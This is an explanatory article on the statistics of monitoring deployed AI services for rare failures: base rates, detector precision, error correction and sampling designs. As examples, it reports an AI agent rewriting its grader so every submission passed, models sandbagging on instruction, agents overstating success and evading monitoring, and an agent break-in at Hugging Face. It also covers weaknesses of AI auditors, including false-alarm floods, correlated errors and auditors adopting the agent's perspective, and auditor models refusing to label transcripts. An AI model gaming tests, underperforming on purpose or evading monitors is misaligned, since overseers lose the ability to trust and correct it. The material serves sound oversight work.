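# Alarm Thresholds and False Alarms When Monitoring AI Systems for Rare Failures

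## What is being counted when an AI service is monitored for rare failures?

Statistical monitoring of an AI service means counting how often a deployed system fails in a defined way, and raising a warning when the count gives good reason to believe that the failure rate has changed or passed a limit. For example, an assistant may give usable instructions for self-harm, invent the result of a search it never ran, or, as an agent with access to a user's files, delete something without being asked. Most users will never encounter such a failure. The statistical tools are mostly older than AI and come from factory quality control and the surveillance of vaccines and drugs.

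A failure that is rare per message can still happen many times a day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied the traffic of OpenAI's chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Asia Business Daily (2025), in *"Make a PPT" to "Recommend a Restaurant"*, gives the study's daily averages as 451 million messages in June 2024 and 2.627 billion a year later. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports roughly 29,000 messages a second from more than 700 million weekly users. Today's volume is probably well above that. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports more than 1 billion weekly users, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Even at the 2025 volume, a failure that occurs once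 in 100,000 messages happens about 26,000 times a day, and one that occurs once in 100 million happens about 26 times a day.

Some published failure rates are higher than either of these. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often answers from GPT-5.4, one of the models behind ChatGPT in March 2026, contained disallowed content, mainly to check forecasts they had made by replaying older conversations. They found unsafe help on self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 answers, hateful content in 39.0 and disallowed sexual content in 110.2. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, so the figures only indicate the order of magnitude.

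### From log entry to alarm

Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much of a painkiller a small child can take, and the answer names a dangerous dose. The service logs the question, the answer, the time, the model version, and perhaps the product and the language. Yao Xie's *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a record as a prompt, a response, and any feedback from the user or a software tool. One message and its answer count as one *interaction*. For an agent, the whole run from the first instruction to the last action is one interaction, even though it can contain hundreds of tool calls.

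A program called a *detector* then reads the entry and decides whether the interaction shows a given failure. Today the detector is often a language model working from a written definition of the failure. Williams and colleagues, for example, had a GPT-5 model label the last answer in each conversation for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some detectors return a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator picks the score above which the label is positive. A positive label on one interaction is a *flag*.

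An operator can use a flag to find bad interactions or to notice changes. To find bad interactions, the operator puts the flag in a queue, and a human reviewer eventually opens the conversation about the painkiller and decides whether the dose was dangerous. The operator can then correct the answer, warn the user or add the case to a test set. To notice changes, the operator only needs to count the flag, and the content of the conversation no longer matters. At the end of the day, the operator divides the number of flags by the number of interactions the detector read, multiplies by 100,000 and compares the result with the *baseline*, the rate expected when nothing has changed. A rate far enough above the baseline sets off an *alarm*.

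A flag therefore concerns one conversation, and an alarm concerns a rate. No single conversation can justify an alarm of this kind, and an alarm points to no conversation in particular. Xie describes the move from one task to the other as a move from the question "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" In symbols, each interaction $t$ yields a number $Z_t$, which can be as simple as 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. A formula $W_t$ condenses all the numbers so far into one measure of evidence for a change, and the alarm sounds at the first moment when that measure exceeds a fixed height $b$:

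$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1, \dots, Z_t) > b\}$$

Most of the statistical work is in choosing $W_t$ and $b$. After an alarm, people have to find out what happened. Xie lists responses ranging from an audit or human review to a fallback system or the suspension of a feature.

The two tasks also need different data, which is easy to overlook because both start from the same log. OpenAI publishes statistics on the topics of ChatGPT conversations, and Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, describes how they come about: a language model classifies 1,000,000 messages a month, and no human reads them. At the traffic of June 2025, that is about one message in 80,000. For estimating a common share, such as the share of requests that concern work, a random sample of that size is ample. For a failure with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 it would contain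 about ten cases a month, enough for a rough rate. As a way of finding the bad interactions it would be close to useless, since nearly all of them lie outside the sample. (The published files would not show even the ten, because OpenAI withholds any cell with 100 or fewer weighted requests.)

A search aimed at suspicious traffic turns up many bad interactions, but the operator learns almost nothing from it about how common they are. OpenAI keeps a test set of real prompts that drew bad answers from earlier models. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time on those prompts and 0.11% of the time in ordinary traffic, a rate about sixty times lower. To measure how common failures are, an operator has to review all the traffic or a random sample of it.

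The rate also depends on how the operator counts. Williams and colleagues count per answer. Counting per conversation would give a higher rate from the same log, because a conversation with ten answers has ten chances to include a failure. Operators watch the rate rather than the number of failures because the number rises with traffic. If 10% more people use a service on Mondays, 10% more failures are expected that day. The rate depends on the detector too. Rijo reports that when OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample from 300,000 to 1,000,000 messages, it also restated the earlier months, so the new series does not line up exactly with the old one. A reader who joined the two would see a shift in behaviour that users had not caused. Changing a detector's instructions partway through a series can create the same false shift.

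### Errors about one interaction, errors about the rate

Two numbers describe how often a detector makes mistakes. Suppose experts have read a test collection and found 200 true failures and 5,000 harmless interactions. The detector flags 180 of the failures, so its *sensitivity*, the share of true failures that it flags, is 90%. The other 20 are *missed failures*. The detector also flags five of the harmless interactions, which are *false positives*. Its false-positive rate is therefore 0.1%, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless interactions that it does not flag, is 99.9%.

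Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common the failure is in real traffic. The share of all interactions that truly show the failure is the *failure rate*, which medical writers call prevalence and psychologists call the base rate. An operator never observes this rate directly and sees only the rate of flags in the log, which includes false positives and leaves out missed failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this by describing their figures as the output of fixed measurement procedures that "have been validated but may be imperfect". *Precision*, the share of flags that are true failures, depends on sensitivity, specificity and the failure rate.

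A *false alarm* is a warning that the failure rate has changed when it has not, whereas a false positive is a wrong flag on a single conversation. A detector can produce thousands of false positives a day without causing a false alarm, as long as the daily number stays about the same and the baseline already includes them. Similarly, a detector that consistently catches only half of all failures will still catch twice as many when the true number doubles. A large, constant background of false positives makes that doubling harder to see, but a detector too inaccurate to judge single conversations may still be good enough to follow a trend, provided its error rates don't drift.

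False alarms would occur even with a perfect detector, because the number of true failures goes up and down by luck.

### How far a count moves by chance

If a small service has one million interactions a day, a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and a detector that never errs, it will count ten failures a day on average. The count will still vary from day to day, just as the number of heads in a hundred coin tosses varies around fifty.

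The coin is in fact the right picture. Each interaction is a toss of a very lopsided coin that comes up "failure" with probability $p$. The number of failures $K$ in $N$ independent tosses follows the *binomial distribution*, which has mean $Np$ and variance $Np(1-p)$. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the usual measure of scatter.) Williams and colleagues use this model for their samples. When $p$ is tiny, $1-p$ is so close to 1 that it drops out, and the variance equals the mean. A simpler formula, the *Poisson distribution*, then does the same work with a single number, the expected count $\lambda = Np$:

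$$P(K = k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. For the small service that is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. By the Poisson formula, the count will be between 4 and 16 on roughly 96 days out of 100. On nearly 3% of days it will be 17 or more, which is at least 70% above the average, even though nothing has changed. An operator who treats every such day as an incident will have about ten false alarms a year from this one counter.

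Larger counts vary more in absolute terms but much less relative to their mean. The standard deviation is 32% of the mean for an expected count of 10 and about 3% for an expected count of 1,000, so cutting the relative error to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. Sample size therefore limits what anyone can learn about the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues drew about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4. Among that many answers, a rate of 110.2 per 100,000 would yield about 770 cases, with a standard deviation of 28, or under 4%. The self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would yield 26 cases, with a standard deviation of 5, or about 20%.

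In practice the operator counts flags rather than true failures, but the arithmetic is the same. Each interaction has a small probability of being flagged, rightly or wrongly, and the number of flags is approximately Poisson with its own mean.

All this assumes that interactions are independent and that the underlying failure rate is constant. Real traffic meets neither condition very well. A user who gets a bad answer may send the same prompt repeatedly, and a trick for getting around a model's safeguards can spread through a forum in an afternoon. Xie's main criticism of the usual statistics of language models is that they treat a chain of interactions as isolated pairs, even though users adapt to earlier answers and the material the model draws on keeps changing. Clustering increases the scatter quickly. If failures came in bursts of five, an average of ten a day would mean an average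 of two bursts, and the standard deviation would be $5\sqrt{2}$, about 7, where the Poisson formula gives 3.2. Williams and colleagues also saw failure rates shift from week to week while the same model was in service, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of that. The square root of the mean should therefore be treated as the least scatter to expect, and an alarm whose threshold allows for no more than that will usually go off too often.

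### A running example

Fixed numbers make it easier to follow how these quantities affect one another. The example below uses an invented service with less than half the traffic ChatGPT handled in mid-2025, and a failure a few times rarer than the self-harm answers in the GPT-5.4 sample. The detector's error rates and the number of reviews are also assumed, not taken from a real product.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
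|---|---|
| Traffic | 1,000,000,000 messages a day, each with its answer |
| True failure rate (baseline) | 1 in 100,000 messages |
| Sensitivity of the detector | 90% |
| Specificity of the detector | 99.9% |
| Human review | 2,000 flagged interactions a day |

The detector reads every message, and the operator knows its sensitivity and specificity exactly, a luxury that real operators do not have.

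## Why are most flags false when the failure is rare?

The service in the running example handles a billion messages each day, of which about 10,000 are true failures. The detector flags 90% of the failures, or 9,000 messages. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,990,000 harmless messages, or 999,990. Only about 0.9% of the 1,008,990 flagged messages are therefore real failures. Most flags are false because there are about 100,000 times as many harmless messages as failures, so even a 0.1% error rate produces far more false flags than true ones.

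Bayes' rule gives the general formula. It converts the probability of a flag given a failure, which a developer can measure on a test set, into the probability of a failure given a flag, which is the precision. Let $p$ be the failure rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. Flagged failures make up a share $sp$ of all messages, and flagged harmless messages a share $f(1-p)$, so

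$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0089$$

It helps to rewrite the formula in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{s}{f} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ratio $s/f$ is 900 in the example, so a flag multiplies the odds of a failure by 900. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so after the flag they are still only about 1 to 111.

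Even if the detector caught every failure, precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate $f$ to a tenth of its current value would raise precision to 8.3%. For half of all flags to be true, $f$ has to fall to about $sp$, or nine wrong flags per million harmless messages, which is a specificity of 99.9991%. For nine flags in ten to be true, $f$ has to fall to about one wrong flag per million harmless messages.

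The failure rate matters just as much. The table keeps the example's detector and traffic but uses other failure rates, including those that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, treated here as exact. Every row has close to one million false flags a day.

| Failures per 100,000 messages | True flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (one in 100 million) | 9 | 0.0009% |
| 1 (the running example) | 9,000 | 0.9% |
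| 3.7 (unsafe help on self-harm) | 33,300 | 3.2% |
| 39.0 (hateful content) | 351,000 | 26% |
| 110.2 (disallowed sexual content) | 991,800 | 50% |

Precision, the share of flags that are true, falls as a model gets safer. If the developer halves the failure rate without changing the detector, precision roughly halves too, and reviewers may think the detector has got worse.

By contrast, an unflagged message has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being a failure, because the detector misses 1,000 failures a day among roughly 999 million unflagged messages.

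### The argument from intrusion detection

People tend to judge a positive result by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is. Psychologists call this the *base-rate fallacy*. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with the usual medical example, in which a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then applies the same reasoning to software that monitors computer systems by reading activity logs and warns of break-ins.

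His imagined site has a few dozen users, one security officer and a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack, twice the failure rate of the running example. Suppose the software catches every intrusion. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its warnings are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure drops only to 58%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 2%, even if the software misses nothing. (What Axelsson calls an alarm is a flag in the terms used here.)

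Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so that last case produces about 100 false warnings and two real ones a day. One person could check them all, but he doubted that anyone would. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and steel mills suggested to him that most people have stopped trusting a device by the time half its warnings are false. He conceded that nobody had run such experiments in computer security, so this part of the argument rests on analogy. He relied on arithmetic, not analogy, to conclude that an intrusion-detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false warnings than by its ability to recognise attacks. He also recommended comparing the number of false warnings with the number of expected intrusions, not with the number of harmless events. By that standard, a false-positive rate of 0.1% in the running example amounts to 100 false flags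 for every failure.

Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement and found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, mostly ones that searched for known attack patterns, but he was unsure they would do as well in the field. He expected the problem to grow because faster computers write more log records, and attacks were unlikely to increase at the same pace. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* later proposed policies that wait before responding, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the system pointless.

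### Why a detector can look excellent in testing

In the running example, a developer testing a detector on ordinary traffic would have to read about 100,000 messages to find one failure. Test sets therefore contain a much higher proportion of failures than traffic does, often about half. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) built such a test set from eleven public datasets on *reward hacking*, in which a model meets a task's scoring criteria without doing the task. They tested six language models as detectors on about 5,000 examples. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 93.4% of cases correctly and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean ones.

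On a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, a detector with that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 90% has a precision of almost 98%. In the traffic of the running example, the same detector with the same error rates would produce 22 million false flags a day alongside the 9,000 true ones, so only about one flag in 2,400 would be true.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under its *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). If a detector returns a score, lowering the threshold for a flag catches more failures but also flags more harmless cases. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector that Quan and colleagues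 tested on all their sources had an AUROC of 0.962.

This definition doesn't include the failure rate, so the AUROC is the same whether failures make up half of the cases or one in 100,000. The area also gives equal weight to all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but in the running example, only rates below about 0.001% give a precision near one half.

Two hypothetical detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.96, can produce very different numbers of false flags. The first scores 96% of failures above every harmless message and the other 4% below every harmless message. With the right threshold, it catches 96% of failures with no false flags. The second scores 4% of harmless messages above every failure and the rest below every failure. It cannot catch a single failure without also flagging 40 million harmless messages a day, and its precision never exceeds 0.025%.

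Pooling several datasets can also make a detector look better than it is because, as Quan and colleagues point out, the pooled figure partly reflects comparisons between easy failures from one dataset and easy harmless cases from another. A single threshold works badly for some models. GPT-5 Nano's AUROC of 0.817 seems mediocre but usable, yet the model flagged 35% of the clean examples at the common threshold.

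### AI auditors on agent transcripts

Agent transcripts are harder to read because a single run can produce millions of words. The main public test of detectors on agent transcripts is MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released in October 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 by hand and found suspect behaviour in 1,676 and none in 1,014. METR presumes the other 8,229 are benign but expects about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong.

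Few of the suspect transcripts arose naturally. METR found 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, partly by looking for odd scores and words such as "cheating". Another 1,505 come from runs in which it told a model to misbehave, mostly by *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability. METR then had a second model remove any mention of the instruction from the agent's written reasoning. Suspect runs make up 62% of the reviewed transcripts, and METR warns against treating the frequency of its labels as a base rate.

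MALT is still hard for detectors. Of the models that Quan and colleagues tested on every dataset, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of agent transcripts, MALT and TRACE, than on the other sources, and their sensitivity was about 25 to 28 points lower. Tasks, transcript length and kinds of cheating all differ between the sources, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

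Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used MALT for a pilot on whether such detectors are fit for large-scale use. They started from METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, without being sure how far to trust the results. Hall and Thompson reran METR's earlier detector tests with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset of risky actions agents had taken for real users. They kept METR's instructions almost unchanged to make the results comparable. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts under those instructions.

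With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one clear case, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that every submission passed, and every auditor recognised it. Results had been similar in METR's own tests in 2025, where the best detectors caught 80% to 90% at the same false-positive rate.

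A false-positive rate of 5% is high when failures are rare. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the pilot, reports a projection of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches at scale. Many reviewers could work with that precision of 40%. But if the auditors' false-positive rate is 5%, that ratio requires misbehaviour in roughly 3% to 4% of runs. At one failure in 100,000 runs, the same auditors would raise at least 5,000 false flags for every true one.

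The share of flags that are true depends partly on how common the misbehaviour is. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe overstatement of success in around 2%, and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about as many. If a detector had 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 5%, about 27% of its flags for either behaviour would be true. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on common benchmarks. At those rates, at least 94% of the same detector's flags would be true. When failures are rare, a large log can produce many false flags. Goodfire mentions an investigation by Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts. If nearly all of them were harmless, a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 24 million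 false flags.

A test set the size of MALT is also too small to show that a detector's false-positive rate is low enough for rare failures. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly flag about one of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs, and it might flag none. If it flagged none, it would score the same as a detector with a false-positive rate a hundred times lower.

### A second detector for the flagged cases

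An operator can pass every flagged message to a second detector and keep only the flags it confirms. The second detector has to read about a million messages a day instead of a billion, so it can be a much larger and slower model. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It then confirms 8,100 of the 9,000 true flags and 1% of the 999,990 false flags, or about 10,000. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, and the two detectors together still catch 81% of all failures.

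The two detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the first detector passes on the harmless messages that look most like failures. For example, a nurse may ask about the lethal dose of a painkiller, or a novelist may want a convincing overdose scene. Two language models working from the same written definition are likely to misclassify the same messages. If the second detector wrongly confirms half of the false flags, about 500,000 remain, and precision is 1.6%, or about 62 false flags for each true one.

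Even a small overlap between the detectors' false flags greatly reduces precision. Suppose that 10% of the false flags are hard cases that the second detector always confirms, and that it confirms only 1% of the rest. Around 109,000 false flags remain, and precision is just under 7%. Adding a third detector that also confirms every hard case would lower precision slightly. It would remove nearly all the remaining easy false flags but none of the 100,000 hard ones, and it would lose another tenth of the true flags.

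When a second detector checks the first detector's flags, the specificity that matters is its specificity on the first detector's false alarms. A specificity of 99% on an ordinary test set is weak evidence of how it will perform on those false alarms. The operator can measure this specificity by running the second detector on a random sample of flags that human reviewers have judged harmless and counting how many it confirms.

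Reviewing models can also make correlated errors because they share a weakness. Hall and Thompson quote METR's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. Several copies of that model could all clear a run for the same bad reason. Hall and Thompson also ask whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company, but they have only begun to study this.

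A second detector is more likely to make different mistakes if it uses different evidence. Goodfire trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text, and found that they catch reward hacking that language models miss when reading the agent's reasoning. This finding is about missed failures, so an operator would still have to check whether the two methods also raise different false flags.

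### Finding cases and estimating rates

Low precision is most harmful when an operator wants to find individual failures. In the running example, reviewers who picked their 2,000 daily flags at random would find about 18 of the 10,000 failures that occurred. For agents, Hall and Thompson similarly consider the models they tested unfeasible when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is on average.

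The arithmetic supports them on the second point, as long as the operator corrects for the detector's errors. If the true failure rate in the example doubled overnight, the detector would raise about 9,000 more flags than the day before. The daily total is normally about a million and, by the square-root rule for Poisson counts, varies by only about 1,000 from day to day. The increase would therefore be obvious within a day, even though more than 98% of the flags would still be false.

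This works only while the false-positive rate stays the same. If that rate rose from 0.100% to 0.101%, perhaps because users had started asking about a new subject, the detector would raise about 10,000 more false flags a day, slightly more than the doubling of real failures added.

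## How can a failure rate be measured with an imperfect detector?

An operator who knows how often a detector errs can work backwards from the rate of flags to the rate of failures. Epidemiologists have done this since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for screening tests. Let $q$ be the share of interactions that the detector flags and $c$ the specificity, with $p$ the failure rate and $s$ the sensitivity as before. True and false flags together give $q = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*:

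$$\hat{p} = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if nothing failed, and the denominator corrects for the failures the detector misses. In the running example, $q$ is 0.00100899, so the estimate is 0.00000899 divided by 0.899, which is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the detector flags failures hardly more often than it flags harmless cases. The denominator in the running example is 0.899, large enough to avoid this problem. But the numerator subtracts 0.00100000 from 0.00100899. The difference is less than 1% of either number, so a tiny error in the assumed specificity can be larger than the difference itself.

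### Small errors in specificity

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, estimating how common HIV was among pregnant women in an East African survey. Of 225 women who took a rapid test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. An earlier validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 uninfected women, one of whom had tested positive. If she had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%. The 2.4% estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity was uncertain.

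In the running example, the failure rate is a hundredth of the false-positive rate, so much smaller errors in the assumed specificity distort the estimate as much. The table shows the flags per million messages and the failure rate an operator would calculate by assuming that specificity is still 99.9%.

| What happened | True flags | False flags | All flags | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
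| Nothing changed | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 1.0 |
| True failures doubled | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 | 2.0 |
| Specificity fell to 99.899% | 9 | 1,010 | 1,019 | 2.1 |
| Specificity rose to 99.901% | 9 | 990 | 999 | −0.1 |

With a million messages, the number of flags varies by about 32 by chance, which hides both the 9 flags added by the doubling and the 10 added by the fall in specificity. With a billion, chance variation shrinks to about one flag per million messages, so both changes are obvious, but the count still can't distinguish them. More traffic reduces random error but not the error from using the wrong specificity, which would also affect an alarm based on the corrected rate.

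The estimate in the last row is negative because fewer flags arrived than the assumed false-positive rate predicts for perfectly safe traffic. Some researchers clip negative estimates to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier based on GPT-5.4. The classifier had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) in a calibration set, so the corrected figure is zero whenever it matches fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Clipping avoids an impossible value in a single estimate, but an operator who averages many days of clipped estimates will get too high a rate, because clipping removes only the errors on the low side.

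Reweighting a detector's flags can fail in a different way when the detector has poor sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations from production agents in which the automated judge flagged nothing, and no reweighting of zero flags can recover the true rate.

Measuring the specificity more precisely takes a lot of reviewing. In the running example, reviewers would have to check about 12 million harmless messages just to bring the standard error of the corrected rate down to the size of the failure rate. At 2,000 a day, that would take 17 years.

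### Human labels

The simplest method is to have reviewers read a random sample of messages and count the failures, so that the detector's errors no longer matter. This works well for common failures. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 presented information as true, despite signs in its own reasoning that it was not, in 322 of every 100,000 answers. At that rate, reviewers reading 2,000 answers a day would find 100 cases in about 16 days, enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 10%. If the rate were one in 100,000, they would find one case every 50 days and need nearly 14 years to find 100.

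The operator can get a far better estimate by reviewing a random sample of the *flags*. In the running example, about 18 of 2,000 randomly chosen flags are true. Each reviewed flag represents about 504 flags, so the estimate is roughly 9,000 true flags that day, with a standard error of about 2,100. Repeating the review daily for a week cuts the relative error from 24% to 9%.

A day of human review can also distinguish a rise in real failures from a drop in the detector's specificity, which the raw count from a billion machine labels could not do. Reviewers find about 35 true flags in 2,000 if real failures double, but still about 18 if specificity slips to 99.899%.

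The method counts only failures that the detector flagged, so the operator still has to divide the count by the detector's sensitivity, and a fall in sensitivity looks like an improvement in the model. The method also assumes that reviewers don't make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of harmless flags, they add about 20 false cases to the 18 real ones. Several independent readings of each confirmed case would reduce that error with little extra work, since so few cases are confirmed.

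### Sampling the suspicious cases more heavily

Reviewing flags and ignoring everything else is an extreme form of a more general method, in which every interaction has some chance of selection but suspicious ones have a higher chance. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has used this method daily for over a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the steps:

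1. A safety model gives each item a risk score.
2. The system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its score, plus a small constant so that no item has a chance of zero.
3. A language model labels the sampled items, and human reviewers check some of its labels.
4. The system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. An item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much.

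The last step, *reweighting*, prevents the heavier sampling from inflating the estimate. The risk score is used only to choose which items to look at, so a worse score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a badly degraded score, the confidence interval widened by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. On Pinterest's real traffic, the method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

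Sampling can favor high scores too strongly. In another simulation, selection by the fourth power of the score filled a fifth of the sample with violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few unlikely selections carried enormous weights and dominated the result. The same problem can arise in the running example. If reviewers spent 1,000 reviews on random unflagged messages, they would find no failures on almost every day. About one day in a thousand they would find one, and because the 1,000 reviews stand for 999,000 messages, the estimate for that day would be about a hundred times too high.

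Williams and colleagues suggest similar sampling for failures too rare for their method, such as those that occur in one in 10 million conversations. This helps only to the extent that the score ranks those failures above ordinary traffic, which is hard to check for a failure that has rarely or never occurred.

A language model does most of the labelling at Pinterest, so false positives are a problem again at the third step. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labeller's false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate; in the running example, it is 99%. They estimate the error rates from items drawn with the same sampling method, since a convenient test set may contain easier cases. When an unusual rise sets off an alert, they label the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the rise is real. They also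 found that ambiguous rules and shifts in subject matter often caused more of the day-to-day movement than sampling error did, and a larger sample does not fix those problems.

### Many machine labels corrected by a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* combines machine labels on all the traffic with human labels on a small random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average machine label and subtract the average amount by which the machine exceeded the humans on the sample:

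$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_i - y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the machine's label and $y$ is the human's, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. $N$ is the number of interactions with machine labels, and $n$ is the much smaller number with both labels. The estimate is correct on average however bad the detector is, and it doesn't require knowing the detector's sensitivity or specificity in advance. If the detector is good, the differences $f_i - y_i$ are nearly all zero, so a small human sample is enough to estimate their average precisely.

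How many human labels does this save? Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb for a refined version that gives the machine labels an adjustable weight. The saving is about $R^2$, the squared correlation between machine and human labels, and they show how to calculate it from the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity. For the detector in the running example, the result depends heavily on how common the failure is:

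| Failure rate | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly all flags are false and the detector's labels barely correlate with the truth. The best weight for those labels is about 0.009, close to the share of flags that are correct. The original version, which gives them full weight, would need about a hundred times as many human labels as a random sample with no detector.

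Chen and colleagues point out that, for yes-or-no labels, the refined version already reaches the theoretical limit for a random sample, so a better formula would not help. To get a more precise estimate, an operator has to change which messages the reviewers read, for example by having them review flagged messages. In the running example, estimating the number of true flags to within 10% takes about 11,000 reviewed flags, while estimating the failure rate with the same relative error takes 10 million random messages.

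### When the detector changes

Specificity can drift because the detector changes or because the traffic does. An operator can prevent drift from detector changes by keeping the model version, written instructions and flag threshold fixed. Williams and colleagues fixed the instructions for each category before they measured it.

Freezing the judge is harder when another company runs the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) notes that a provider can update a model without announcing it, so a falling quality score may mean either a worse product or a stricter judge. Li's remedy is an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge scores repeatedly. The anchors never change, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. Li tested this in simulations with an artificially harsher judge. With 200 anchors and one scored after every fifth item, the monitor correctly identified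 the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one scored after every twentieth item, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 runs, because the false signal about the product arrived long before the anchors had produced enough evidence.

Li was looking for shifts of several percentage points in average scores. Two hundred anchors are too few to detect a fall in specificity from 99.9% to 99.899%, which means ten more false alarms per million harmless messages. To detect a change that small, an operator can run the old and new detectors on the same many millions of logged messages. Because the messages are identical, any lasting difference in the flag rate comes from the detector, and nobody has to read the messages to measure it.

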